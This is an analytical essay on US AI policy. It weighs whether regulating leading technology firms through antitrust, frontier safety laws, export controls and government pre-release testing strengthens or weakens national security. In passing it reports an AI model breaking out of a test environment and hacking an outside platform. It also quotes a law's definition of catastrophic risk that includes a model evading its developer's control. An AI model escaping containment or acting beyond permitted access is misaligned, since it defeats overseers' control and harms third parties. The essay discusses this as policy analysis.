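# Regulatory Burden and AI Safety Oversight: Does Restricting Leading Technology Companies Cost Security?

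## How regulation, company burden and national security are linked

Regulatory burden is the expense, staff work, delay, forced design changes, legal exposure and uncertainty that a rule creates for a company. Safety oversight means outside checks on how a company builds, tests and releases advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as audits, incident reports and government testing before release. American policymakers disagree about how much burden the country should accept in return for oversight, and both sides cite national security. One side fears that rules on the largest technology companies will slow the United States in its competition with China, while the other fears that without rules these companies will release dangerous systems or lose control of them.

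Both views appear in official texts. In a December 2025 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Donald Trump described a race with adversaries and wrote that American AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Ten weeks earlier, California had enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a safety law for the most advanced models. In the act's findings, available in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature praised the state's lead in AI and the technology's likely benefits, but also recorded a concern that advanced systems developed without care could pose catastrophic risks. The two documents deal with largely different rules, companies and dangers, which public debate often conflates.

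### Five kinds of rule

Competition law limits how a dominant company may treat its rivals and which companies it may buy. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled under it that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in online search. Remedies in such cases can make a company share data or change its contracts, but they have little to do with how an AI model behaves. The security objection to these remedies is that weakening a national champion helps its foreign competitors. A national champion is a large domestic company that a state favours or shields because it seems to serve the national interest.

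Platform and content law governs what people publish and see online. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to distribute AI-generated intimate images without consent, according to the National Law Review. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) described more than a dozen bills on children's online safety moving through a House subcommittee, some with age checks or new disclosures.

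Most state AI laws concern the use of AI in ordinary life. The National Law Review lists Colorado's duties for organisations that deploy high-risk systems, Utah's disclosure requirements, and Illinois's laws on biometric data and employment. An employer that screens job applicants with somebody else's software can fall under such a law even if it has never trained a model.

Frontier safety laws apply to companies that build the most capable general models, known as frontier models. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. California and New York have both passed laws of this type, which are often confused with other state AI laws. A critic may have Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination in mind, but the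 proposed remedy, a general federal override, would also remove California's rules on catastrophic risk. The law firm Pillsbury distinguishes between the two kinds of law in its account of federal policy.

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it supplies a technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. They complicate this debate because they burden a leading American company in order to protect the American lead. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, is the usual example. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then, and that lawmakers of both parties wanted tighter limits. Somebody can oppose safety rules and support export controls, or the reverse, without contradiction,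 because different regulations have different effects on security.

### Which companies count as leading

In September 2026 six companies signed a one-page voluntary safety accord with the White House, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) lists the leading companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. Their businesses differ widely. Nvidia sells chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly build models. Google trains its own models, rents out computing power and owns part of Anthropic, a direct competitor.

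Large technology firms also invest in the developers and act as their suppliers. Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans an IPO as early as 2026, FT reports*. After Anthropic's stock market listing, Amazon will own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Neither stake carries votes, and Anthropic's founders keep control. Both investors are also major cloud providers and commercial partners of the company.

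The distinction affects which companies a rule burdens. A competition ruling could restrict what Amazon invests in Anthropic without affecting Anthropic's safety testing. A frontier safety law mainly burdens the developer, not its investors. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The total includes affiliates' revenue, so a large parent company cannot avoid these duties by training the model in a small subsidiary. A shareholder without control is not an affiliate. A cloud provider or chip maker comes under the law only if it trains such a model itself.

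The leading companies disagree about regulation. In the 2026 midterm elections, Public First, a group that Anthropic partly funded, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter oversight, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million in support of light federal rules.

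### Two meanings of security

For those who worry most about burden, national security mainly means staying ahead of rival states. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump chose in October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy, said, "The risk of not being first is high" (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026). Security in this sense is relative, and one can roughly measure it by how many months separate the best American and Chinese models, or by how soon each country's armed forces and intelligence services put new models to use.

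Supporters of oversight more often mean the prevention of misuse, accidents and loss of control. California's legislators named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and systems that escape human control. The statute turns that worry into a definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

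- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Information that people could already find elsewhere in similar form does not count. Thresholds vary between laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported nearly the same figures in a bipartisan federal draft from June 2026, including the $500 million revenue threshold.

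A measure that reduces misuse of AI can also narrow a country's lead over its rivals. If a developer holds back a model for two months to fix a weakness that would help hackers, misuse becomes less likely, but the lead may shrink. Other measures, such as protecting model weights, can serve both goals. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model. A rival state could use stolen weights to narrow the American lead, and criminals could use them to cause harm. The plans that large developers publish under SB 53 must explain how they protect unreleased weights, so this safety rule can also help protect the lead.

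Federal policy mixes the two senses freely. In his June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump promised a cybersecurity effort that enhances "both our national security and our global AI dominance". James Turgal, a cybersecurity executive writing in SC Media, tried to connect the two by arguing that a country that builds capabilities faster than it can defend against them has acquired a liability. That may well be right about cyberattacks, but a legislator can't use it to work out how many weeks of delay a given safeguard is worth.

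### The trade-off argument in five links

The claim that regulating leading companies weakens the country is a chain, and each link depends on the one before:

1. A rule imposes a cost on a company.
2. The cost slows the company down.
3. The delay shrinks the national lead over rival states.
4. The smaller lead harms national security.
5. That harm exceeds the security the rule adds.

Speakers often go straight from the cost of compliance to the harm to security. In his December 2025 order, Trump is fairly specific about the cost, saying that 50 state regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". But a start-up that trains no frontier model has no duties as a developer under SB 53, so its troubles with other state laws are weak evidence of how much frontier safety laws burden the leading companies. The order also doesn't compare the security a state law might add with the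 security it might take away, so the fifth link is missing. Turgal, summarising the case against regulation, says the lead could also shrink if talent, capital and research move abroad. A company could relocate without slowing down, but the remaining links would still have to hold.

Suppose that a hypothetical company, Halden, is nine months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor, and a rule requires it to report serious incidents to the government. The argument that this rule harms national security depends on several steps, and any of them could fail. Halden may already write such reports for its own board, so the rule adds almost no expense. If the reports do cost $2 million a year, Halden may hire a few lawyers without moving any engineers off the next model. If they delay each release by two weeks, the competitor may fall two weeks behind as well, because it learns mainly by copying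 Halden's releases. If the lead does shrink by two weeks, the armed forces may notice no difference, because they take a year to adopt any new model. Even if the smaller lead does some real damage, an incident report may help other companies fix a security flaw that criminals could have used to reach the power grid.

Now suppose that Halden must instead wait six months for a licence before every release, and that the licensing office has nobody who can test a model. Halden's costs rise and its releases are delayed. The competitor, this time working independently, cuts Halden's lead from nine months to three. A hostile intelligence service gets powerful hacking tools before American network operators have prepared for them, and the licensing office catches no safety problems. All five links hold in this case, so the rule has made the country less safe.

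This five-step argument is less likely to hold than any single step in it. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole argument would have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). It could still matter at those odds, because a one-in-three chance of a grave loss can outweigh a certain but trivial gain. The case for oversight also depends on several steps. A rule has to reveal a danger that the company would have missed or ignored, somebody has to act on the finding, and the action has to prevent harm.

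### Preemption, pre-release review and CAISI

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains that a federal statute or regulation can displace state law expressly or by implication. Under floor preemption, according to a guide from Duke University (2022), federal law sets minimum requirements and leaves stricter state laws in force. Ceiling preemption displaces the stricter laws as well. If Congress gave developers 30 days to report a serious incident, California's 15-day deadline would still apply under floor preemption but not under ceiling preemption. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute observed in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that the power to preempt ultimately lies with Congress. The December 2025 order therefore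 relies on lawsuits, agency proceedings and conditions on federal grants while it asks Congress for a statute.

Pre-release review is government testing of a model before the public can use it. In a voluntary system, the developer chooses whether to take part, as under the June 2026 order, which provides for up to 30 days of government access. In a mandatory system, the developer could not release the model without the government's approval, much as a drug maker needs approval for a new medicine. The testing can be intrusive. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by NIST, the federal standards institute, developers often hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can see what the model can do. Some testing can take place in classified settings.

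The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department within NIST, runs these tests. The Biden administration founded its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023, and the Commerce Department under Trump renamed it and gave it a more industry-oriented mandate. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, all under voluntary agreements. Since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

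NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks for CAISI that cover both meanings of security. Staff test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, assess foreign systems, and work against foreign regulation that they consider burdensome to American technology. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also drew a contrast with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI can help industry write standards, but they are voluntary.

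### Timeline

- October 2023: President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.
- January 2025: Trump revoked the Biden order. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) gives the reason as a perceived threat to American competitiveness against China.
- 29 September 2025: California enacted SB 53, the first frontier AI law according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.
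- 11 December 2025: Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they judged onerous and called for a single national standard.
- 2 June 2026: Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework for government access to advanced models before release.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, with margins that Lau and colleagues put at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House.

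## The argument that restricting leading companies weakens national security

The best-developed case against restricting leading technology companies began as a defence against competition law, years before California passed its frontier safety law. In 2019, when two-thirds of Americans said they would break up the largest firms, the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2019) warned that doing so could weaken national security, a risk the debate had largely overlooked. These companies contribute directly to military and intelligence operations, and their size can be an asset in that work. Carnegie also said that keeping the companies intact carried security risks, which later versions of the argument mostly leave out.

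### From company size to military technology

The fullest version of this argument is *Why Big Tech Matters for National Security*, an article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF assumes that military and economic power will depend on leadership in a few technologies, above all AI, quantum computing and semiconductors. Research in these fields is expensive and often fails. A company with enormous sales can spread the cost over many products and customers, so it can take on projects that a smaller firm could not afford. ITIF cites OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, whose computing cost it puts far above $100 million, and Google's long programme to build quantum computers. Google's results also helped smaller quantum companies raise money by showing investors that the technology could work.

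According to ITIF, the United States relies mainly on private firms to pay for this research, while China's government finances its own leading companies. An earlier ITIF article, *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China*, adds that American public debt rules out subsidies on the Chinese scale. If a court split up Google, then, ITIF would expect neither the resulting companies nor the government to replace the lost research. Advocates of breakups answer that a larger number of small firms would produce more patents. ITIF concedes that they might, but considers patent counts a poor measure because the technologies that matter most for security need concentrated spending.

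ITIF says that the top five American technology companies invest over $150 billion a year in research and development, more than any country except the United States and China. It doesn't name the companies or give a year for the figure. According to the earlier article, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple were among the world's top research spenders in 2021 and together outspent the 81 largest Chinese-owned spenders.

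If the $150 billion covers the same five companies, it includes all their research, on phones, online shopping and advertising as well as AI and chips, and the total doesn't show how much of that work has a military use. The comparison with countries is also loose. National totals normally include research by businesses, so the American total already contains much of this spending. The five also don't include OpenAI, Anthropic or Nvidia, three of the companies at the centre of the dispute over AI rules.

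The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, gave a more relevant number in summer 2025, when it wrote that the largest technology firms had committed $320 billion to AI in that year alone. This is good evidence that leadership in AI takes a great deal of capital, but weaker evidence that a single undivided corporation has to hold it. OpenAI trained GPT-4 as a separate company with Microsoft's backing, and ITIF itself cites a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest up to $500 billion together in data centres and energy. The plan shows that separate companies can pool very large sums by contract, though not that start-ups could do the same, since none of the three is small.

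### Why timing matters to CSIS and R Street

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) emphasizes timing more than scale. In CSIS's *Innovation and Antitrust in Competition with China*, he accepts that good research links antitrust measures to more innovation, but argues that the benefit arrives slowly while the damage to companies is immediate. In the meantime, China could gain an irreversible lead. Lewis notes that breaking up Standard Oil had largely domestic consequences, whereas harming Apple today may help Huawei and, with it, Chinese intelligence. He concludes that the United States should not harm its "de facto national champions" during the contest, and that it can experiment with antitrust later if China declines.

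This argument is more careful than ITIF's because it still works if breakups eventually produce a stronger industry. But it depends heavily on the claim that ground would be lost "irreversibly". If American firms could recover in five years, the setback might be worth accepting for more innovation afterwards. Lewis says that great powers have permanently lost industrial position since the 1900s, but he gives no example in which antitrust was the cause. ITIF and R Street do offer possible examples in the cases against RCA, AT&T, IBM and Xerox, after which foreign rivals gained ground.

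R Street wrote its version of this argument for the Trump administration's antitrust officials, who were still pursuing Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple a week after the White House published a plan for American leadership in AI. R Street adds that large firms buy start-ups, which lets early investors get their money out and so encourages them to invest.

Both authors object mainly to remedies that would break up a company, and neither asks for a general exemption from regulation. R Street wants enforcement to continue against specific violations of the law. Lewis calls action essential on privacy and on self-preferencing, the practice of favouring one's own products on a platform that rivals also use.

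### How the argument spread to AI rules

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, applied the China argument first to antitrust and later to AI. In May 2019, while still on the board of Google's parent company, he said that there was no legal basis for a breakup and that "regulatory bias" in the West gave China an advantage, according to Boing Boing's *Big Tech* (2019). Axios' *Eric Schmidt's China alarm* (2022) reported that he opposed both breakups and AI regulation aimed at problems that had not yet appeared. In April 2023 he rejected a proposed six-month pause in AI development because it would "simply benefit China", Fortune (2023) reported. A month later he said that the industry should set its own guardrails because outsiders could not understand what was possible, and that he hoped the main companies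 would agree not to race to the bottom (Fortune, 2023).

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI and cryptocurrency czar until spring 2026 and still co-chairs the president's science and technology council, treats unnecessary regulation as the main threat to American innovation. In June 2026 he said the country was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and every month counted. He therefore warned in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that an "FDA for AI", modelled on the federal agency that approves medicines, could cause the United States to lose the race.

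In July the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that topped coding leaderboards within a day, and Sacks cited it as an example of "how you lose the AI race" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*). The investor Vinod Khosla instead blamed American immigration policy, and the AI critic Gary Marcus questioned whether American companies were getting enough for the trillion dollars they were spending. A strong Chinese model suggests that the American lead is small, but it can't show which policy is responsible.

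In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that companies must make their products safe or step aside for others who can, and that China would "race ahead" during a pause. According to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he would rather rely on product liability, under which a company pays for harm its product has caused, than on government approval. A laboratory that fears its own technology can slow down without the government's permission. CBS News also notes that Sacks has invested in SpaceX and Facebook, whose owners both build advanced models, which is a reason to check his claims but doesn't make them false.

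Trump set out his own reasons in a run of statements in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on AI companies to slow down:

- On 13 September, in Ireland, Trump said that the United States led China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". He allowed that "we can put guardrails" but named none, according to Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*.
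- On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He also accused critics of a conspiracy that pleased only China and warned against killing the "Golden Goose", as Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power* reported.
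- On 22 September, at the United Nations, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and refused to stifle something that would be bigger than the industrial revolution. He likened warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he called failed predictions, but also said "we have to be careful", according to Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. The Justice Department would watch the technology closely, he added in remarks that appear in Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

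The UN speech dealt with international control, so it has little bearing on a domestic duty to report incidents. The September statements as a whole also aren't a case for leaving companies alone, because Trump claims wide power over them and his administration has used it. Roytburg (2026) recounts in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Trump's disagreement with supporters of safety laws is therefore partly about who should decide and by what procedure. An official's discretion can burden a company more than a published rule, because no lawyer can say in advance what will satisfy the official.

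### Whether the reasoning fits safety laws

ITIF's argument is about scale. A breakup divides a research budget, separates teams and may leave no successor able to pay for the next large project. A duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident has none of these effects. If such duties cost each of ITIF's five companies $20 million a year, the total of $100 million would be less than 0.1% of their $150 billion in research spending. For a developer just above California's $500 million revenue threshold, the same $20 million would be up to 4% of revenue, which is a real burden but would not break up the company. Evidence that large firms can afford research that small firms can't therefore supports the case against breakups but has almost no bearing on disclosure or audits.

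Sacks's version depends on a different mechanism, delay, so the type of rule matters a great deal. If every new model had to wait three months for approval, and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the wait would use up between a third and a half of a lead of six to nine months. An incident report comes after the event and need not hold up any release. An audit would delay a release only if the company had to wait for the result. Sacks's figures therefore support a serious argument against a slow licensing system, but not against reporting.

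Even the licensing case needs qualification. A fixed three-month wait would delay each release by three months, but the delays would not add up from one model to the next. If the rule covered only public release, the company could still use the new model in its own research during the wait, and the armed forces might get early access. A rule that stopped training would do more damage, because it would delay the research itself. Chinese developers might also slow down. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), an article by a scholar of international relations and technology, argues that they rely partly on copying American models.

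Some opponents of safety laws also allege regulatory capture, in which a regulator or rule comes to serve the companies it is meant to govern. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing capture through "fear-mongering" and of causing a "state regulatory frenzy" that damaged start-ups. Vice President JD Vance voiced a similar suspicion in September 2026, when he compared the companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse.

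Regulatory capture may well be a real danger, but it is hard to reconcile with the national-champion argument. If safety rules protect the largest developers from competition, they strengthen the companies whose size ITIF considers a security asset. Start-ups would lose out, but ITIF thinks many of them are too small to withstand Chinese competition anyway. Anyone who holds both views has to explain why security depends on large companies when the proposed policy is a breakup, but on small ones when it is a safety law.

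### The fear that small duties will grow

The best reply is that duties should be judged together because they accumulate. One state's reporting form is a small burden, but fifty states can each write their own definitions and deadlines, which is why Sacks wants a single national rulebook. Duties also invite litigation. Once a company publishes a safety plan, a plaintiff or a state attorney general can search it for promises the company failed to keep, and the company's lawyers may delay releases that its engineers consider ready. A government that has learned to inspect models may also later demand the power to block them.

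Sacks predicted this last step in November 2026, days after Democrats won Congress. He expects them to create a federal AI department that must approve every frontier model, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Several proposals described there show that the prediction isn't far-fetched:

- Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, campaigned for a cabinet-level agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a pause or shutdown.
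- Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bipartisan bill that would let the government block models it judged unsafe, with a right for companies to challenge the decision in federal court.
- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced a bill under which the secretary of homeland security could order AI products slowed, suspended or shut down.

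Support for blocking powers thus extends well beyond Democrats, but it remains unproven that disclosure laws lead to them. El-Sayed asked for a powerful agency outright, not as an extension of a reporting requirement. Congress could enact licensing whether or not companies already file incident reports, so defeating a modest law would not reliably prevent a stricter one.

Sacks also expects regulators to use their approval power to suppress "disinformation and misinformation", citing government pressure on social media companies during the COVID-19 pandemic. The three proposals above address unsafe models and emergency shutdowns rather than political speech. His worry would be a good reason for any licensing law to set narrow grounds for refusing a license.

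The complaint about litigation is a problem for Sacks in particular, because product liability also works through lawsuits. A company facing liability must guess what a jury will later consider careless, and a single large verdict could cost more than years of reporting. From his point of view, liability does have the advantage that no official can hold up a release.

The reply's most convincing point is that rules accumulate, since different states can impose different duties on the same model. But this is an argument against having many separate rules, and one national safety law would solve the problem just as well as having no safety law.

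### The claim about democratic values

R Street also argues that the AI race will decide whether the developed world adopts AI systems that carry the Chinese government's values of censorship and social control. On this view, which doesn't depend on weapons or intelligence, American leadership would protect free expression abroad, and anything that weakened American companies would put that freedom at risk.

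This argument holds only if foreign customers choose models mainly for their capability and if models carry their home country's political values into use. R Street gives no evidence for either. Price and openness also influence which models people adopt. Developers abroad can adapt an open model such as Kimi K3, which makes what it says less dependent on where it came from. If Sacks is right that Washington could turn model approval into a system of censorship, American origin would not guarantee American values either. The claim about values is therefore a stronger argument against rules on what a model may say than against rules on reporting dangerous incidents.

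### Which links have evidence behind them

The argument that a rule's burden on companies leads to a net loss of security has five steps, and at each step the case against breakups relies on different evidence from the case against safety rules.

| Link | Case against breakups | Case against safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| The rule imposes a cost | ITIF supports it with research spending and the economics of scale | Sacks and Trump assert it without an estimate |
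| The cost slows the company | ITIF and R Street offer past antitrust cases, whose meaning their opponents dispute | Follows directly for a long approval wait; assumed for disclosure and reporting |
| The national lead shrinks | ITIF and R Street point to foreign firms that gained market share; Lewis argues that the loss could be permanent | Sacks estimates the lead at six to nine months but assumes that China would not slow down too |
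| The smaller lead harms security | ITIF names technologies with military uses but traces no specific military loss | Trump assumes it when he says that whoever wins AI wins |
| The harm exceeds the security gained | Lewis compares immediate risks with later benefits, without measuring either | Sacks and Trump argue that the dangers are overstated |

The last step in the argument matters most in the dispute over safety laws, because a rule that prevents no harm isn't worth even a short delay. Sacks said in June that there was "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe, but in the same interview he described Anthropic's Mythos model as being at the level of a cyber weapon. Trump told reporters in September that critics were raising things that "won't happen". Roytburg notes that two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging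 Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Because of that incident, opponents of safety laws can't treat the benefit of oversight as zero, though it doesn't establish that a catastrophe is likely or that a disclosure law would have prevented the hack.

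## The argument that oversight of leading companies strengthens national security

Supporters of oversight reject the premise that burdening leading companies must weaken national security. Some think a handful of companies have too much power and want to use competition law to reduce it. Others think advanced AI is dangerous whoever builds it and want outside checks on every developer near the frontier. These policies can be adopted separately, since a court could break up Google without making the new companies test their models, and Congress could require tests of every model without breaking up Google.

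### Concentrated power as a weakness

*The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech* (2020), by the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman, argues that Schmidt and Facebook's leaders had it backwards when they warned that breakups would help China. One reason it gives is that many of the big technology companies were deeply involved in China themselves. Google had announced an AI centre in Beijing, Amazon ran a large cloud business in the country, and Microsoft had built a version of Windows for the Chinese government. China's doctrine of civil-military fusion obliges private firms to share technology with the armed forces, so an American company working there may help the Chinese military without knowing it. Beijing can also put pressure on a company that needs Chinese customers or factories.

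Sitaraman expects a market of many smaller companies to be harder for China to pressure, because some of them will never enter the country. He rejects the opposite view, that a monopolist is rich enough to ignore China while small firms on thin margins are not, because the giants of 2020 were still trying to get in. His evidence fits Nvidia, which wants to sell chips in China, better than OpenAI and Anthropic, which didn't build their businesses on Chinese customers. A breakup also wouldn't stop the resulting companies from dealing with China, whereas an export control could do so directly.

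Sitaraman's point about military suppliers has held up better. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in 2019 that 67% of 183 major weapons contracts had involved no competition. A sole supplier can charge more, and the extra money goes to its shareholders instead of research. If that supplier fails, the Pentagon has no alternative. Sitaraman expects the same to happen with software as it becomes central to defence. It hasn't happened in AI yet. The Pentagon could designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, presumably because other developers could take its place. The risk of depending on one supplier is a good reason to keep several, though not necessarily to break up any of them.

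The dispute over innovation is older. *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring* (Ellis and Frederick 2022), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites the economist Kenneth Arrow, who explained in 1962 why a dominant company gains less from a new product than a newcomer does. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from an old product and could earn $12 billion from a better one. The better product would add only $2 billion a year for that company, because it would replace the old product's sales, but up to $12 billion for a newcomer. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that a protected company might innovate more, since it has the money for research and can keep the rewards. ITIF's argument about scale is a version of Schumpeter's.

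Sitaraman has two replies to the claim that AI needs scale. First, he notes that Facebook would still have billions of users without Instagram and WhatsApp, so a breakup need not leave a poor company. Second, the government could fund research, build a shared pool of public data, and make dominant companies open their data to others. The first reply is convincing for Facebook. The second depends on Congress, and R Street says the largest firms committed $320 billion to AI in 2025, which is more than all federal spending on research and development. A breakup without the public money would leave the gap that ITIF predicts.

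### Critics on the left and the right

Ellis and Frederick reached a similar conclusion to Sitaraman from the opposite side of politics. Congress was then considering two bills, one to stop large platforms from favouring their own products and another to open phones to rival app stores. Former security officials warned that the bills would expose American data and networks to hostile states. Ellis and Frederick call the companies' security claims self-serving and note that all 12 officials who signed a 2021 letter had ties to large technology companies. Those ties don't prove the letter wrong, but Ellis and Frederick also checked its claims against the bills. The first bill denied its protections to any company under a foreign adversary's control, and both allowed security measures that applied equally to rivals.

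Ellis and Frederick also dispute the label "national champion". Chinese champions take direction and subsidies from the Communist Party, while Washington has no comparable control over Apple or Google. In 2016 Apple reportedly agreed to a deal worth about $275 billion to develop China's economy and technology, and in 2018 Google refused to continue Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract. Ellis and Frederick put more trust in newcomers such as Anduril, Palantir and SpaceX.

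Some of this is out of date. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* reports that Google dropped its ban on weapons work in February 2025 and that Meta offered its models to the government for national security. SpaceX has since become one of the leading AI companies. Its rise supports the claim that newcomers matter, but also means that successful newcomers may themselves be incumbents a decade later.

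AI Now, a research institute critical of the industry, is mainly interested in how companies and their allies use talk of a race. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) follows it through three policy fights:

- Against antitrust, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing in 2018 warned that a breakup of Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies".
- Against privacy law, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce said that a federal bill could hold American companies back in a global race with China.
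- Against AI rules, a policy group that Schmidt chaired favoured "non-regulatory approaches", without defining them clearly.

AI Now's best evidence against the claim that regulation puts American companies at a disadvantage to China is that the Chinese government had also tightened regulation of its own industry. It had stepped up antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent and passed data protection laws. AI Now acknowledges that Beijing may have wanted control more than competition. The institute also cites a finding that is awkward for Schmidt, from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which he chaired. The commission called the consolidation of the AI industry a threat to American competitiveness.

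In its later work, AI Now describes how companies once used the race argument mainly to resist rules and now also gain investment and subsidies from it. The argument has become less reliable for chip makers because it also justifies export controls that shut Nvidia out of a large market.

The left and right agree on less than they appear to. Sitaraman wants large public research programmes, while Ellis and Frederick also object to platforms' power over online speech. None of these works proposes testing frontier models before release, so a reader can accept all their arguments about monopoly and still be undecided about safety law.

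### What happened after AT&T, IBM and RCA

Both sides look for proof in three companies that once dominated American communications and electronics.

The Justice Department sued AT&T, the national telephone monopoly, in 1949. Under a 1956 settlement the company kept Western Electric, its equipment maker, but had to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of most businesses other than telephone service. A second case ended with AT&T giving up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional firms in 1984. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had raised a security objection in 1981, urging the Justice Department to drop the second case because the armed forces relied on AT&T's network.

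Sitaraman uses AT&T to show what a protected company may hold back. Its research arm, Bell Labs, developed a recording device in the 1930s that could have become an answering machine, but managers blocked it because they feared people would make fewer calls. Ellis and Frederick tell the same story and say the delay lasted more than 20 years. The economist Martin Watzinger and three colleagues studied how other companies used the patents made free by the 1956 settlement. They found a lasting rise in innovation outside telecommunications but none within it, where AT&T could still shut out competitors.

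In a 2020 essay, "Who Lost Lucent?", ITIF's founder, Robert Atkinson, counts AT&T's breakup among the causes of the American telephone equipment industry's decline. The breakup left the regional companies free to buy from foreign suppliers, while many foreign markets stayed closed to American ones. AT&T spun off its equipment business and most of Bell Labs as Lucent in 1996. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006 and now belongs to Nokia of Finland, so no American company of similar size competes with Huawei in mobile networks. But Lucent also contributed to its own decline by choosing to lend heavily to young telephone companies that collapsed after 2000.

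A 1956 settlement required IBM to sell its machines as well as lease them. In 1969 the Justice Department sued again, hoping to break the company up, but it dropped the case in 1982 without obtaining an order. Sitaraman, following the legal scholar Tim Wu, argues that the case worked anyway because IBM avoided conduct that might look unlawful, which left room for Apple, Lotus and Microsoft. Japan meanwhile supported NEC, Panasonic and Toshiba as national champions and, on Wu's account, did worse.

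ITIF lists IBM among the companies whose foreign rivals gained ground after an antitrust case. Each side is right about part of the industry, since Japanese firms overtook American makers of memory chips in the 1980s while American firms led in personal computers and software. It is also unclear how much the lawsuit influenced IBM's most important decision, to let Microsoft supply the operating system for its 1981 personal computer and sell it to others too. IBM was in a hurry, and buying software was faster than writing it.

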